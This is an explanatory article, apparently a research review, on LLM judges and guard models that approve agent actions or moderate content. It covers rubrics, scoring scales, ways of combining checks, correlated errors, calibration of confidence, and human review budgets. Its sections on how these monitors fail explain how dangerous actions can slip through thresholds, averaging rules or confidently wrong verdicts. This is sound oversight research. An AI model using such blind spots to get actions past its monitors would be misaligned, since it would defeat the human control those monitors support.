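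Researchers have also used Laya to detect harmful content, but *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (2026) found that a similar model, Jev, clearly did better in most settings. Laya reads its options differently from a judge that writes text, so its exact rates don't carry over to an ordinary LLM judge, but the problem does. Khan and L cite earlier findings that reordering the options changes the accuracy of text-writing models by several points. The smallest Gemma model in the medical triage tests was also sensitive to which letter stood for which option.

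### How many levels of risk

Developers also choose how finely the judge grades risk, and in a rubric they make this choice for every criterion. *The Prompt Report* (2024), a survey of prompting methods, lists yes-or-no answers, scales from 1 to 5 and from 1 to 10, scores between 0 and 1, and worded levels such as "poor" and "good". It suggests that worded levels can help a model interpret the scale.

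A short scale gives many different cases the same score. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) had judges rate responses one at a time, then checked whether the response GPT-4 preferred in each pair got the higher score. On a scale from 1 to 5, it did in only 50.1% of pairs when the judge was a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, and in 16.9% with one of the other judges. Many of the remaining pairs were ties. The ratings were also unstable across ten runs on the same response, with at least one in five differing from the most common rating.

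More levels should break some of the ties, but the judge then has to place more boundaries, nine on a ten-level scale compared with two on a three-level scale. Lin's models could hardly use labels without definitions. "7 out of 10" means more than "tomil", but it still leaves the difference between a 7 and an 8 undefined.

Variation in a model's risk ratings changes an approval decision only when it crosses the cut-off. If the software blocks everything rated 4 or 5, an action whose rating varies between 3 and 4 will be approved on some runs and blocked on others, but variation between 1 and 2 has no effect. A longer scale lets a team move the cut-off in smaller steps, which gives it finer control over the trade-off between false blocks and false approvals. If the only options are "approve" and "block", the model sets the cut-off itself, and the team can move it only by rewriting the instructions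 or, if the software has access to them, by using the token probabilities.

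## Does splitting a judgement into a rubric make it better?

With a single `decision` field, the model has to weigh all the risks at once. A rubric splits the judgement into narrower questions, which the model answers, and software usually combines the answers into a verdict.

Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, a survey of rubrics, borrow three terms from education. A holistic rubric gives one overall judgement, an analytic rubric scores several qualities separately, and an atomic rubric reduces each criterion to a yes-or-no question. A developer who wants separate criteria must also decide whether the judge answers them all in one output or in one call each. In the backup case, a single output might look like this:

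```json
{
  "user_asked_for_this": "no",
  "can_be_undone": "no",
  "stays_on_this_machine": "yes",
  "exposes_no_secrets": "yes"
}
```

An overall verdict takes little compute and lets the judge assess risks in combination. Reading a private key and sending a web request may each be harmless, but an agent that does both could leak the key. But a verdict of "approve" doesn't show whether the judge assessed if the action could be undone.

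Listing the criteria in one output makes each answer visible and still needs only one call. However, each answer can depend on the ones before it, so a mistaken "yes" to the first question can affect the rest.

Judging each criterion in a separate call prevents one answer from influencing another. But the model then won't assess the risks in combination unless one of the criteria covers that. Separate calls also make a missing answer more likely. If 1 call in 500 returns nothing usable, about 2.4% of cases judged on 12 criteria will lack at least one answer.

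### Spillover between criteria

When human examiners form a good general impression of an essay, they give it higher marks for everything, including spelling. Researchers call this the halo effect. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, looked for it in 12 models that graded Brazilian exam essays on five competencies, with all five scores in one JSON object. Good essays tend to be good in several ways, so some correlation between the scores is legitimate. Sunkavalli therefore measured the correlation that remained after using a statistical model to account for the essay's quality and the judge's harshness.

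Scoring each competency in a separate call halved the halo effect. It makes sense that half remained, since the model still receives the whole essay in each call and the same general impression can influence every score. Sunkavalli found no credible evidence that the halo effect was stronger in models than in trained human examiners. An initial comparison suggested it might be, but the result reversed when people and models used the same scoring scheme.

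The order of the criteria can also change a judge's scores, according to earlier evidence cited in *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System* (2025).

A weaker halo effect does not necessarily make verdicts more correct. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) is the broadest comparison of judging one criterion per call with judging the whole rubric at once. It tested three inexpensive models both ways on about 5,000 criterion judgements from nine human-labelled datasets, including chemistry answers, medical advice and learners' essays.

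Accuracy differed significantly in only 4 of the 27 comparisons. Two models did about 6 points better on the essays when they saw the whole rubric, while one lost 5 points on a set of long answers and another lost 4.5 on chatbot replies. Separate calls required about five times as many requests but cost only 1.2 to 1.8 times as much.

Individual verdicts changed more than these averages suggest. Switching arrangements changed 24%, 12% and 23% of the three models' verdicts. Repeating the whole-rubric run on a sample changed 14%, 7% and 12%, so the arrangement had an effect beyond ordinary randomness. The two main runs were eight days apart, though, and a provider may have updated a model in between.

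When a model call about a yes-or-no criterion failed, Rao and Callison-Burch's software recorded the criterion as "unmet". In an approval system, this default would block the action if the criterion were "the action can be undone", but would clear it unchecked if the criterion were "the action destroys data".

### What separate scores reveal

The same researchers built the software for those tests. By default, it makes one call per criterion. In *Autorubric* (2026), Rao and Callison-Burch tried it on 100 invented chatbot conversations, some of which deliberately mixed good and bad qualities, such as a natural style and wrong facts. A language model wrote both the conversations and the reference labels.

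The judge, Gemini 3 Flash, matched the label for factual accuracy, a yes-or-no criterion, 87% of the time. On four graded criteria, such as helpfulness, it matched the label exactly only 38% to 58% of the time, but came within one level 85% to 93% of the time. It flagged 70% of the replies that were too short but only 14% of those that were too long. An overall score would have hidden its weakness on long replies. But without a comparison to a judge that gives only an overall score, these results don't show whether judging the criteria in separate calls improved accuracy.

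The judge marked students' chemistry answers against 27 yes-or-no criteria with 78.0% accuracy. Adding five marked examples to the prompt raised accuracy to 80.7%. The examples corrected 54 verdicts but made 32 correct ones wrong. A small, older model trained specifically for this task reached 86.8%.

### The same checks in three formats

The layout of a team's criteria may matter much less than their content. Asgari, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, tested this with reports on computer security. They invented 12 cloud systems and planted two security problems in each, such as a folder of payroll files that anyone on the internet could read. For each system they wrote two correct reports and four flawed ones, each with a different flaw: a missed problem, an invented problem, a problem put in the wrong place, or exaggerated consequences.

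A judge saw the full inventory of the system, a report and a set of checks. Asgari and colleagues presented the same checks as a yes-or-no list, as one paragraph that the judge applied as a whole, or as items to score from 1 to 5. A report passed the list only if every answer was "yes", and passed the scored version only if every score was at least 4. The table gives the share of correct reports that passed when Claude Sonnet 5.5 was the judge:

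| Checks | Yes-or-no list | One paragraph | Scored items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six written by hand | 95.8% | 97.9% | 95.8% |
| Twelve written by Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.2% | 4.2% | 8.3% |

Both sets of checks caught every flawed report in all three formats. Claude Haiku 5.5 and Opus 5.5 gave similar results with the lists, passing 96% to 100% of correct reports with the handwritten checks and at most 4% with the other set.

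The machine-written checks failed good reports because they included requirements that weren't part of the task. For the payroll folder, one check required the report to recommend turning off public access, but the agent's job was only to report the problem. Adding relevant handwritten checks let the judge catch more flawed reports without failing more correct ones. It caught 52% of flawed reports with two checks, 74% with four and 100% with six, and it passed 95.8% of correct reports each time.

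The handwritten checks had a large advantage because their author knew which problems the researchers had planted. In a further test, the researchers added one more real problem to each system's inventory, so a previously correct report now missed something. The handwritten checks caught none of these 12 omissions. Similarly, a team that writes a rubric for approvals can write specific checks only for the dangers it has thought of.

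### Judging without criteria

Asgari and colleagues also asked the judges simply whether each report was correct. All three passed every correct report, but Sonnet also passed 100% of the reports that had missed a planted problem, Haiku 83% and Opus 75%. The judges were given the inventory and could have found the missing problem, but the prompt never mentioned completeness.

A general scale gave less predictable results. The judges rated each report from 1 to 5 on how well-grounded, complete and useful it was. When a report needed a 5 on all three to pass, Haiku passed 12.5% of correct reports, Sonnet 56.2% and Opus 79.2%. The pass rate depended heavily on the judge because the models differed in what they scored as a 5.

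### Asking a model to improve the rubric

In Asgari and colleagues' tests, having a model review a rubric for gaps and ambiguities usually made the rubric worse. After Opus revised the handwritten checks four times, the share of correct reports that passed fell from 97% to 6% in one run and 11% in another, mainly because Opus added requirements for advice on fixing the problems.

Examples with known verdicts worked much better. The researchers showed Opus 36 reports marked "pass" or "fail", along with the judge's answers. One revision raised the pass rate for correct reports from 6% to more than 80% and still caught every flaw. In that revision, Opus treated advice as optional and added an open question about whether the report mentioned every other real weakness. That question caught all 12 unexpected omissions. When the researchers then asked Opus to review the rubric without labels, it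 deleted the question in nearly every system, calling it "vague" in one of its notes. The share of these omissions caught fell to 25% in one run and 8% in another.

To find out which checks were useful, Asgari and colleagues gave one point for each flawed report caught, divided equally among the checks that had failed it. A check received the full point if it was the only one to fail the report, in which case deleting it would let the report through. They divided blame for failing correct reports the same way. Across 12 series of revisions, the models deleted 186 checks. Of these, 78 were the only check to catch some flawed report, and only 2 had ever failed a correct one.

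The researchers then used these scores to screen each revision and barred changes to any check that came from a person or from the labelled examples. This kept 9 of 10 revised rubrics within 5 points of their original quality. Each comparison used only 24 to 36 correct reports, but the largest effects are far too big to be chance. All the judges and revisers were Claude models.

Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *RESEARCHRUBRICS*, found a similar problem when a model rewrote criteria. Experts had written 2,593 criteria for judging long research reports. Adding short examples to these improved the judges' agreement with people by 1 to 3 points, but when a language model expanded them with extra explanations and examples, agreement on yes-or-no verdicts fell by 19 to 22 points.

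### Yes or no, or partly

Sharma and colleagues also compared two ways of grading each criterion. Judges and experts labelled it satisfied, partially satisfied or not satisfied, and the researchers then merged the last two labels to get a yes-or-no version. They measured agreement with macro F1, which scores the judge on each label separately and averages the scores, so a rare label counts as much as a common one. Macro F1 was 0.72 to 0.76 with two labels and 0.53 to 0.57 with three.

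Part of this gap comes simply from having fewer labels. If a judge says "partially" and a person says "not", merging the two labels turns a disagreement into an agreement without changing either judgement. A judge that guessed at random between equally common labels would score about 0.50 with two labels and 0.33 with three. So the result supports using yes-or-no criteria where software needs a firm answer, but it doesn't show that a judge reads a report more accurately when it has only two options.

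The merge changed "partially satisfied" to "not satisfied". This is the cautious choice for a criterion such as "the user authorized this", but not for one such as "the action destroys data", where partial destruction would be recorded as "no".

### Agreement among judges and agreement with people

Splitting a judgement can make different judges agree more. In *Prosa* (2026), Malaquias Junior, Bonás and colleagues had three models judge 16 chatbots on 1,000 Brazilian Portuguese conversations. When the judges gave each reply one overall score, the two judges that differed most gave the same rank to at most 7 of the 16 chatbots. When the judges used about 13 yes-or-no criteria per conversation, all in one output, the number rose to 14. After the researchers removed criteria that every chatbot passed, that every chatbot failed or that seemed unreliable, all 16 ranks matched.

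These averages over many conversations hide disagreement about individual replies. After the filtering, all three judges gave the same answer on 84% of the individual criteria. The researchers used the judges' own rankings to decide which criteria to remove, and did not test whether the final ranking matched people's opinions.

In Han and Kim's *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026), a model split existing rubrics into smaller criteria, five judges applied them, and the model rewrote the criteria on which the judges disagreed most. On a set of news summaries, agreement among the judges rose by 0.069 (Krippendorff's alpha). Rewriting other criteria gave almost no improvement, so the procedure had chosen the right ones to clarify. But the judges' agreement with experts did not detectably change. Rank correlation fell by an estimated 0.007, and the data are consistent with anything from a loss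 of 0.037 to a gain of 0.021.

Neither kind of agreement clearly improved on medical conversations or chatbot dialogues. Merely presenting the original rubric as a list of smaller criteria slightly lowered agreement among the judges on two of the three datasets.

A clearer rule can make judges agree on the wrong thing. Suppose a team's judges disagree about whether deleting old backups would destroy important data, and a model clarifies the rubric by defining "important" as "used in the last 90 days". The judges will now all approve the deletion, even if the team still needs the backups.

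### What a split judge can overlook

Splitting can also direct a judge's attention to what an answer contains and away from what it leaves out. In *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, Zhang (2026) gave judges a question, a complete reference answer and a candidate answer, and asked whether the reference supported the candidate fully, partly or not at all. Correct but incomplete answers counted as partly supported.

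One prompt told the judge to break the candidate into claims and check each against the reference. Another asked for an overall judgement using a short rubric that mentioned completeness. A third told the judge to break the reference into claims and check whether the candidate covered each of them, and a fourth asked for both breakdowns. On a dataset where half the candidates left out half the answer, accuracy was:

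| Judge | Split the candidate | Overall judgement | Split the reference | Split both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.8% | 85.0% | 97.5% | 90.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 56.5% | 72.0% | 93.3% | 80.3% |
| Gemini Flash Lite | 55.0% | 69.8% | 86.8% | 75.5% |

When GPT-4.1 split the candidate answer into claims, it recognized only 16% of the incomplete answers. Every claim in an incomplete answer is true, so a judge that checks the claims one by one finds nothing wrong. Splitting the reference answer instead gives the judge a list of what the candidate answer should contain.

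Splitting the candidate answer matched or beat the overall judgement on a different dataset, where the wrong answers contradicted the reference. The results also depend on what counts as incomplete. When Zhang relabelled 60 of the answers by hand using a more lenient standard, splitting the candidate answer did slightly better than the overall judgement.

The prompts also listed the verdict before the claims, which may have weakened all the split designs.

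*Time to REFLECT* (2026) reports a different pattern for omissions in research agents' work. Judging one step or passage at a time was better at revealing missing evidence and incomplete coverage, while judging the whole record was better at revealing shallow reflection and work that had drifted off topic. This is compatible with Zhang's finding if a judge of a single passage knows what that passage should contain, much as Zhang's best judges had a list from the reference.

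For the backup case, this suggests basing the rubric on what a safe deletion requires, not on what the agent says. The agent may correctly state that the files are old, take up 400 gigabytes and would free that space if deleted. The judge will detect that there is no second copy only if it checks for one.

### Combining the answers

The rule for combining a judge's answers to a rubric can change the verdict even if the answers themselves stay the same. Asgari and colleagues saw this when they graded chatbot responses for faithfulness to a source. When a response had to pass all ten machine-written checks, only 41% of faithful responses passed. When the judge read the same checks as one paragraph, 75% did. The judge could then overlook one doubtful inference in an otherwise faithful response, whereas with separate checks a single doubt was enough to fail it.

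If the checks make mistakes independently, the chance that a good case passes all of them is the product of the individual chances:

> chance of passing all checks = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

If a system allows an action only when it passes all twelve checks, and each check independently passes 97% of harmless actions, the system allows 0.97¹² = 69% of harmless actions and blocks the other 31%. With 20 such checks, it would block 46%.

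A team can reduce these false blocks by allowing an action to fail some checks, but it may then approve a dangerous action that one check correctly flagged. The table compares four rules for the twelve checks. The last column assumes that one check detects the danger and that each of the others still fails by mistake 3% of the time.

| Rule | Harmless actions blocked | Dangerous actions approved |
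|---|---|---|
| All twelve must pass | 31% | 0% |
| At most one may fail | 5% | 72% |
| At least nine must pass | Less than 0.1% | Over 99% |
| Three checks have a veto; at least seven of the other nine must pass | 9% | 0% if a veto check detects the danger |

In Asgari and colleagues' data, allowing one failed check lets more correct reports pass, but it can also let flawed ones through. With one machine-written rubric, it raised the share of correct reports that passed from 6% to 69%, a far larger increase than any rewording by self-review produced. But with the rubric that Opus had revised using labelled reports, it would have let through the 24 of 72 flawed reports that failed exactly one check.

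An average has the same weakness as the third rule in the table, even when it gives serious risks more weight. Sharma and colleagues weight each criterion from −5 to 5, add up the points earned and divide by the highest possible total. They note that a report scoring 60% might have dangerous gaps or might be sound but lack polish.

Suppose an approval system uses this formula, gives "can be undone" a weight of 5 and eleven minor criteria a weight of 1 each, and approves anything that scores at least 75%. An action that fails only "can be undone" scores 11 ÷ 16 = 69%, so the system blocks it. If the team later adds eight more minor criteria and the action passes them all, it scores 19 ÷ 24 = 79% and goes ahead, though it is no safer than before. A veto on "can be undone" would block the action however many criteria the team added.

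Unanswered criteria need a rule as well. Autorubric lets a judge mark a criterion as impossible to assess, and the developer chooses whether to leave that criterion out of the score, give it zero or partial credit, or treat it as a failure. Leaving it out works for scoring quality but not for approving an action. If the judge can't determine whether another copy of the backups exists and the software leaves that criterion out, the deletion could get a perfect score on the remaining criteria.

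### When the errors are correlated

The 69% figure depends on the checks making their mistakes independently. The share of good cases that pass all twelve could be as high as 97%, if every check wrongly fails the same 3%, or as low as 64%, if no two checks ever fail the same good case. On the security reports, multiplying the individual pass rates predicted the overall rate to within 2 points, but this is a weak test because each system had only three correct reports.

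Correlated errors therefore mean fewer false blocks when every check must pass, but they also make extra checks less useful for catching danger. Suppose two checks guard against the same danger and each misses it 15% of the time. If their misses are independent, both miss it only 2.25% of the time. If the second misses 80% of the cases the first misses, both miss it 12% of the time, so adding the second check only lowers the miss rate from 15% to 12%.

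Several criteria judged by the same model are likely to share errors. If the model mistakes a backup folder for temporary files, it may wrongly conclude that deleting the folder can be undone, that the user would want it deleted and that nothing important is at stake. Judging each criterion in a separate call doesn't prevent this, because the model can misread the folder in every call.

The same arithmetic applies to a panel of judges that vote. Take three judges that each have a false approval rate of 15% and a false block rate of 10%:

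| Rule for three judges | False approvals, independent errors | False blocks, independent errors | Both rates, identical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority decides | 6.1% | 2.8% | 15% and 10% |
| All must approve | 0.3% | 27.1% | 15% and 10% |
| One approval is enough | 38.6% | 0.1% | 15% and 10% |

A majority vote of three judges greatly reduces both kinds of mistake if their errors are independent, but it is no more accurate than a single judge if their errors are identical.

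Rao and Callison-Burch found that real judges are often close to the second case. They compared 84 confident errors by Jev, which scores a list of options as Laya does, with three ordinary LLM judges' verdicts on the same criteria. Of those verdicts, 96% gave the same wrong answer as Jev, compared with about 50% if the errors had been independent. Some of these may not have been real errors, because human labellers had disagreed on 62 of the 72 criteria that several people had labelled.

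The middle verdict of the three LLM judges was not significantly more accurate than the best single judge's verdict on any of the nine datasets. More expensive models from the same three companies repeated Jev's errors almost as often, in 95% of their verdicts.

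## Can the confidence attached to a verdict be trusted?

A verdict of "block" doesn't show how close the judge was to approving. Many teams therefore store a confidence score with each verdict, so that software can act on the clear cases and send the doubtful ones to a person. The score can come from the judge's own text, its token probabilities or repeated runs, and these methods may give very different scores for the same judge.

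### Where the number comes from

The simplest method is to add a field to the schema:

```json
{
  "reason": "The user never mentioned backups, and there is no sign of another copy.",
  "decision": "block",
  "confidence": 90
}
```

The model writes this 90 like the rest of the text, so the number depends on the instructions and on what comes before it. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) compared prompts and found that those with a scale from 0 to 100 and those that allowed for uncertainty in the reasoning worked best. In this object, the model writes "block" before it rates its confidence.

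Software can instead read the probability the model gave to the token "block" when it wrote the decision. This needs no extra output, but not every provider returns token probabilities.

The third method is to run the same request several times and count the verdicts. If the judge blocks the deletion in seven of ten runs, its confidence in blocking is 70%. This works even without a schema. In *Task-Aware Calibration*, Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2026) use a second model to convert free-text answers to labels, so that "Very harmful text, so a rating of five" counts as a 5.

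A model's token probabilities and its written confidence are not interchangeable. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) notes that either can be well calibrated when the other is not.

### Two ways to score confidence

The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts verdicts into groups by confidence and compares each group's average confidence with its accuracy:

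> ECE = the sum over all groups of (share of verdicts in the group) × |accuracy − average confidence|

The Brier score looks at each verdict separately. The outcome is 1 if the verdict is right and 0 if it is wrong:

> Brier score = the average of (confidence − outcome)²

Lower is better for both. Here are two invented judges that each get 78 of 100 verdicts right:

| Judge | Confidence and results | ECE | Brier score |
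|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% on 70 verdicts, 63 right; 60% on 30 verdicts, 15 right | 0.065 | 0.143 |
| B | 78% on all 100 verdicts, 78 right | 0 | 0.172 |

Judge B is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for choosing which verdicts to check. Judge A is overconfident in both groups, but half of its less confident verdicts are wrong, so a reviewer would know to check those. The Brier score reflects this difference, which the ECE misses. *CALIBER* (2026) likewise warns about models that report their average accuracy for every case.

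### Confidence made by removing the alternatives

Suppose a judge may answer only "deny" or "allow", and its raw probabilities for the first token are 0.03 for "deny" and 0.01 for "allow". Masking all other tokens rescales these to 0.75 and 0.25, so software will log 75% confidence in "deny", although 96% of the probability was on other tokens. A judge with raw probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25 would produce the same log entry. Logging the sum of the two raw probabilities as well would distinguish the judges, since it is 0.04 for the first and 1 for the second.

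Rescaling the probabilities of the permitted labels does little when they already add up to nearly one. They typically did in *Reasoning's Razor* after the model was given the start of a JSON object, up to the opening quotation mark of the classification.

In *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) examined forced choices in cases where the model would have started its answer with something else. They asked five small open models to pick the better of two responses by giving a single character, and showed each pair in both orders. On a set of technical questions, three Qwen3 models would still have begun with something other than a permitted label on 12% to 49% of pairs. For those pairs, the researchers took the more probable of the permitted labels as the model's choice. Under this method, the models picked a different response 89.7% of the time when the order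 was swapped, almost always because they favored the response they saw first. When the models could write out an answer, their choice changed 47.5% of the time.

The problem hardly showed in accuracy, which differed by less than one percentage point in seven of ten tests because the models were close to guessing on these pairs either way. The choice of labels also mattered. Qwen3-8B began with a permitted label on 51% of pairs when the labels were X and Y, and on 68% when they were 1 and 2. Villuri and colleagues didn't measure calibration, but a probability that mostly reflects which response came first is weak evidence of which is better.

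### Models built for moderation

Guard models are language models trained to label requests or replies as safe or harmful. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, tested nine of them on 12 benchmarks, measuring confidence by the probabilities of the label tokens, rescaled to sum to one. The lowest average expected calibration error (ECE), which measures the gap between confidence and accuracy, was 14.4% for requests (WildGuard) and 11.4% for replies (MD-Judge). Several models made most of their predictions with 90% to 100% confidence.

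Good classification did not ensure good calibration. On requests that used tricks to get past safety training, WildGuard caught most harmful requests with few false alarms (F1 score of 92.8%), but its ECE was 34.9%. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) finds a similar problem in WildGuard and the newer Qwen3Guard, which classify well but give less reliable confidence than the paper's own model. That model had an average ECE of 8.75%, the lowest in the comparison.

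A common fix is temperature scaling, which divides the log-odds of every verdict by one constant fitted on labelled examples. With a constant of 2, a confidence of 99% becomes 91%. Liu and colleagues found this useful for verdicts on replies. For verdicts on requests, they had more success with contextual calibration, which estimates a model's built-in preference for one label and corrects for it.

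Temperature scaling can't change how the cases rank by confidence, though. If a judge gives 99.99% to all its verdicts and a fifth of them are wrong, scaling can bring every confidence down to 80%. The judge is then calibrated, but as with judge B, its confidence doesn't help separate right verdicts from wrong ones.

### What a single score leaves out

When a judge rates something on a scale, its token probabilities form a distribution over the scores, and a program that reads only the top score discards the rest. Suppose a judge rates the risk of two deletion requests from 1 to 5:

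| Request | Probabilities | Top score | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old log files | 2: 90%, 3: 10% | 2 | 2.1 |
| Database backups | 2: 50%, 3: 10%, 5: 40% | 2 | 3.3 |

The most likely score is the same for both requests. Their averages differ, but the backup request's average is still below 4, so a program that blocks scores of 4 or higher would approve it. The probability of a 4 or 5 may be more useful for approval decisions. It is zero for the log files and 40% for the backups.

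Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, compared the probability-weighted average of a judge's possible scores with its single most likely score. They had four 2024 models rate or compare pairs of replies, and counted a judgment as correct if it favored the reply people preferred. The average was more accurate in 92 of 120 cases. Much of its advantage came from breaking ties. When GPT-4o rated replies from 1 to 9 without writing its reasoning, both replies had the same most likely score in 17% of pairs, and the average favored the reply people preferred in 72% of those.

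*TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) proves that two distributions can have the same most probable score but different averages, as in the table. Its method asks the judge for a score out of 100, averages the possible scores weighted by their probabilities, and converts the result back to the original scale. With Llama-3.1-70B as the judge, this reduced the share of pairs in which ratings conflicted with the judge's direct comparisons from 23.32% to 14.89%. A related method for comparisons reduced circular or contradictory preferences from 15.22% to 4.40%.

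TrustJudge's scores are better for ranking than as probabilities. Its formula applies an exponential to the probabilities themselves. If used as printed, it pulls every score toward the middle of the scale, so a team that switched to these scores could not keep its old cut-off.

### How reasoning narrows the distribution

All this depends on the judge spreading its probability over more than one score. Wang, Zhang and Choi found that written reasoning removes much of that spread. When GPT-4o rated single replies, the standard deviation of its scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.103 without reasoning and 0.039 with it. On the original nine-point scale, it fell from about 0.8 points to 0.3. When GPT-4o chose between two replies, the standard deviation fell from 0.065 to 0.002.

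The effect is visible in their results for safety questions, where the judges rated each reply separately:

| Judge | Reasoning, top score | Reasoning, average | No reasoning, top score | No reasoning, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 89.3% | 90.3% | 88.5% | 89.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 76.2% | 73.0% | 78.2% | 80.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 79.9% | 79.9% | 75.7% | 79.6% |
| Prometheus-2-7B | 65.9% | 65.7% | 73.4% | 76.6% |

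Using the average improved all four judges by 1.2 to 3.9 points without reasoning, but helped only GPT-4o with reasoning. Reasoning made little difference to the best result for GPT-4o and Mistral, and the other two judges did better without it. The judges' reasoning was only a brief explanation, and the researchers tried one reasoning prompt for each type of judgement.

Later tests show the same narrowing in models that reason at length. Xu (2026), in *Cherry-pick Override*, gave gpt-oss-120b, an open reasoning model, factual claims with evidence. The model returned JSON with a reasoning field followed by a verdict of supported, refuted, conflicting evidence or not enough evidence. Across 279 responses, the probability of the verdict token was always at least 99.998%. Yet in 57 of them, the model chose "supported" or "refuted" when the correct label was "conflicting", so at least 20% of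 these near-certain verdicts were wrong. In all 57, "conflicting" was not among the 20 most likely tokens.

Xu concludes that the model makes its decision while reasoning and only restates it in the verdict token. The token's probability therefore depends on the reasoning the model happened to write, not on any other reasoning it might have written.

Suppose the judge's reasoning mentions in 70% of runs that the backups have no second copy. In those runs it blocks the deletion with 99.9% probability, and in the rest it approves with 99.9% probability. Every run then shows near-total confidence, but about three in ten approve the deletion. The token probability measures how firmly the verdict follows from the reasoning, and gives almost no information about whether the reasoning is good.

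### Better verdicts, less useful probabilities

A team that wants fewer false blocks usually raises the probability of harm at which its software blocks. *Reasoning's Razor* tested a Llama model trained for safety classification and found that this worked less well when the model was allowed to reason. With reasoning and a cut-off of 50%, the model caught 76.9% of unsafe texts and wrongly flagged 15.3% of safe ones. When the researchers raised the cut-off until at most 1% of safe texts were flagged, it caught only 13.8% of unsafe texts, compared with 40.0% without reasoning at the same limit.

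This happened because mistakes became as confident as correct verdicts. In one example, the probability that a harmless text was unsafe rose from 9% to 99% as the model reasoned about it. No cut-off can separate such an error from a text that really is unsafe. The researchers found the same trade-off in three models designed to reason, QwQ-32B, K2-Think and a version of DeepSeek-R1. Reasoning tended to raise overall accuracy but lower the share of unsafe texts caught under the strict limit.

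In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, Na (2026) found an even sharper contrast between two guard models that read text and images. The reasoning model gave 99.8% of its verdicts a score of practically zero or one. At a 1% false block rate, it kept only about a tenth of its ability to catch harmful content. Na's own guard, which computes a probability without generating any text, had an ECE of 4.3%, or 1.5% after temperature scaling. The two models also differ in design and training, so reasoning may not explain the whole gap.

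Reasoning can still help judges. A reasoning field greatly improved some of Lin's classifiers, and *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* found that on hard comparisons, a weaker judge, Qwen3-30B, became much less stable without reasoning, while DeepSeek-V3 held up or improved. A team can also combine the scores from a run with reasoning and a run without it. In *Reasoning's Razor*, this kept most of the first run's accuracy and the second run's better performance at strict limits. The second run takes little compute because it needs only a single token.

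### Written numbers and repeated runs

Researchers disagree about whether written confidence is better than token probabilities. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) had a judge compare 490 pairs of answers. In the group where token probabilities most strongly favored the first answer, they averaged 98%, but that answer won only 61% of the time. When the judge wrote down a probability instead, the highest group averaged 88%, and the first answer won 76% of the time. The written probabilities were still poor in places. In one group they averaged 69%, but the first answer won only 46% of the time.

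*Reasoning's Razor* found the opposite, with token probabilities doing far better than written confidence when false blocks were limited to 1%. On several datasets, written confidence caught no unsafe texts under that limit. The two results may be compatible, because one concerns how well the numbers match reality and the other how well they rank cases. Models tend to write the same few numbers. If 3% of harmless texts get the same top number as the dangerous ones, any cut-off that flags the dangerous ones also blocks that 3%, which exceeds the limit. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) shows more generally that which source does better can depend on how researchers measure it, even for the same answers.

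Written confidence was also a poor guide to which verdicts were wrong in Xu's study. A panel of three judges wrongly chose one side on 28 claims with conflicting evidence, and its average confidence was above 85% on 24 of them. Raising the confidence threshold enough to remove these errors would also have removed correct verdicts.

Repeated runs avoid part of the problem with reasoning, because each run can produce a different reason. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) tested open models in 30 settings and found that agreement between runs had the best Brier score of the confidence sources it compared, but took about ten times as much computation. The confidence that models stated in writing changed with the format of the request.

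Agreement between runs still can't reveal a mistake that the judge makes every time. Many of the reasoning guard's verdicts on text were wrong, but only 2.5% of them changed when Na made it write its reasoning again. Running such a stable judge ten times would add little to running it once.

### Deciding when to call a person

Confidence scores can be useful even when they are inaccurate, as long as wrong verdicts tend to get lower scores. Setting aside the half of cases in which Na's guard was least confident cut its error rate from 17.2% to 5.5%, but few teams could afford to have people review that many cases.

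Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Auditing the Judge*, studied a review budget of 5%. With a fixed budget, only the ranking matters, so temperature scaling would not change which cases a person sees. They also give a formula for the errors that remain:

> error rate among unreviewed verdicts = overall error rate × (1 − share of errors caught) ÷ (1 − share of verdicts reviewed)

If 10% of verdicts are wrong and reviewing 5% of all verdicts catches 30% of the errors, 7.4% of the unreviewed verdicts are still wrong. On mathematics answers, Gulati and Wunder compared the judge's yes-or-no token probability with a small classifier that uses the judge's internal activity. The classifier found more errors in all six tests, by 1.3 to 22.5 percentage points, but it requires labelled examples and access to the judge's internals, and it did worse on a dataset it had not trained on.

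In *LLM Performance Predictors*, Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026) had language models moderate content and return JSON with a written confidence and a digit for the verdict: 0 for no, 1 for yes, 2 for inconclusive evidence and 3 for an unclear policy definition. A simple statistical model then predicted whether the verdict was right from the digit's token probabilities, the written confidence and any "inconclusive" label. If the prediction fell below a threshold chosen to minimize cost, a person reviewed the case.

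GPT-4o-mini judged about 900 text items and got 150 wrong. The combined system sent 148 items to a person, while the cheapest method based on token probabilities alone sent 331. Bachar and colleagues report costs of $38 and $132, but their formula leaves out the cost of each caught mistake and then subtracts it again. Working backward from their figures, both methods caught about 100 of the 150 mistakes. With that error corrected, the totals are roughly $123 and $219, compared with $127 for no review. The combined system therefore needed less than half as many reviews as the other method, but it saved only about $4 over no review, assuming a review costs 64% as much as a mistake.

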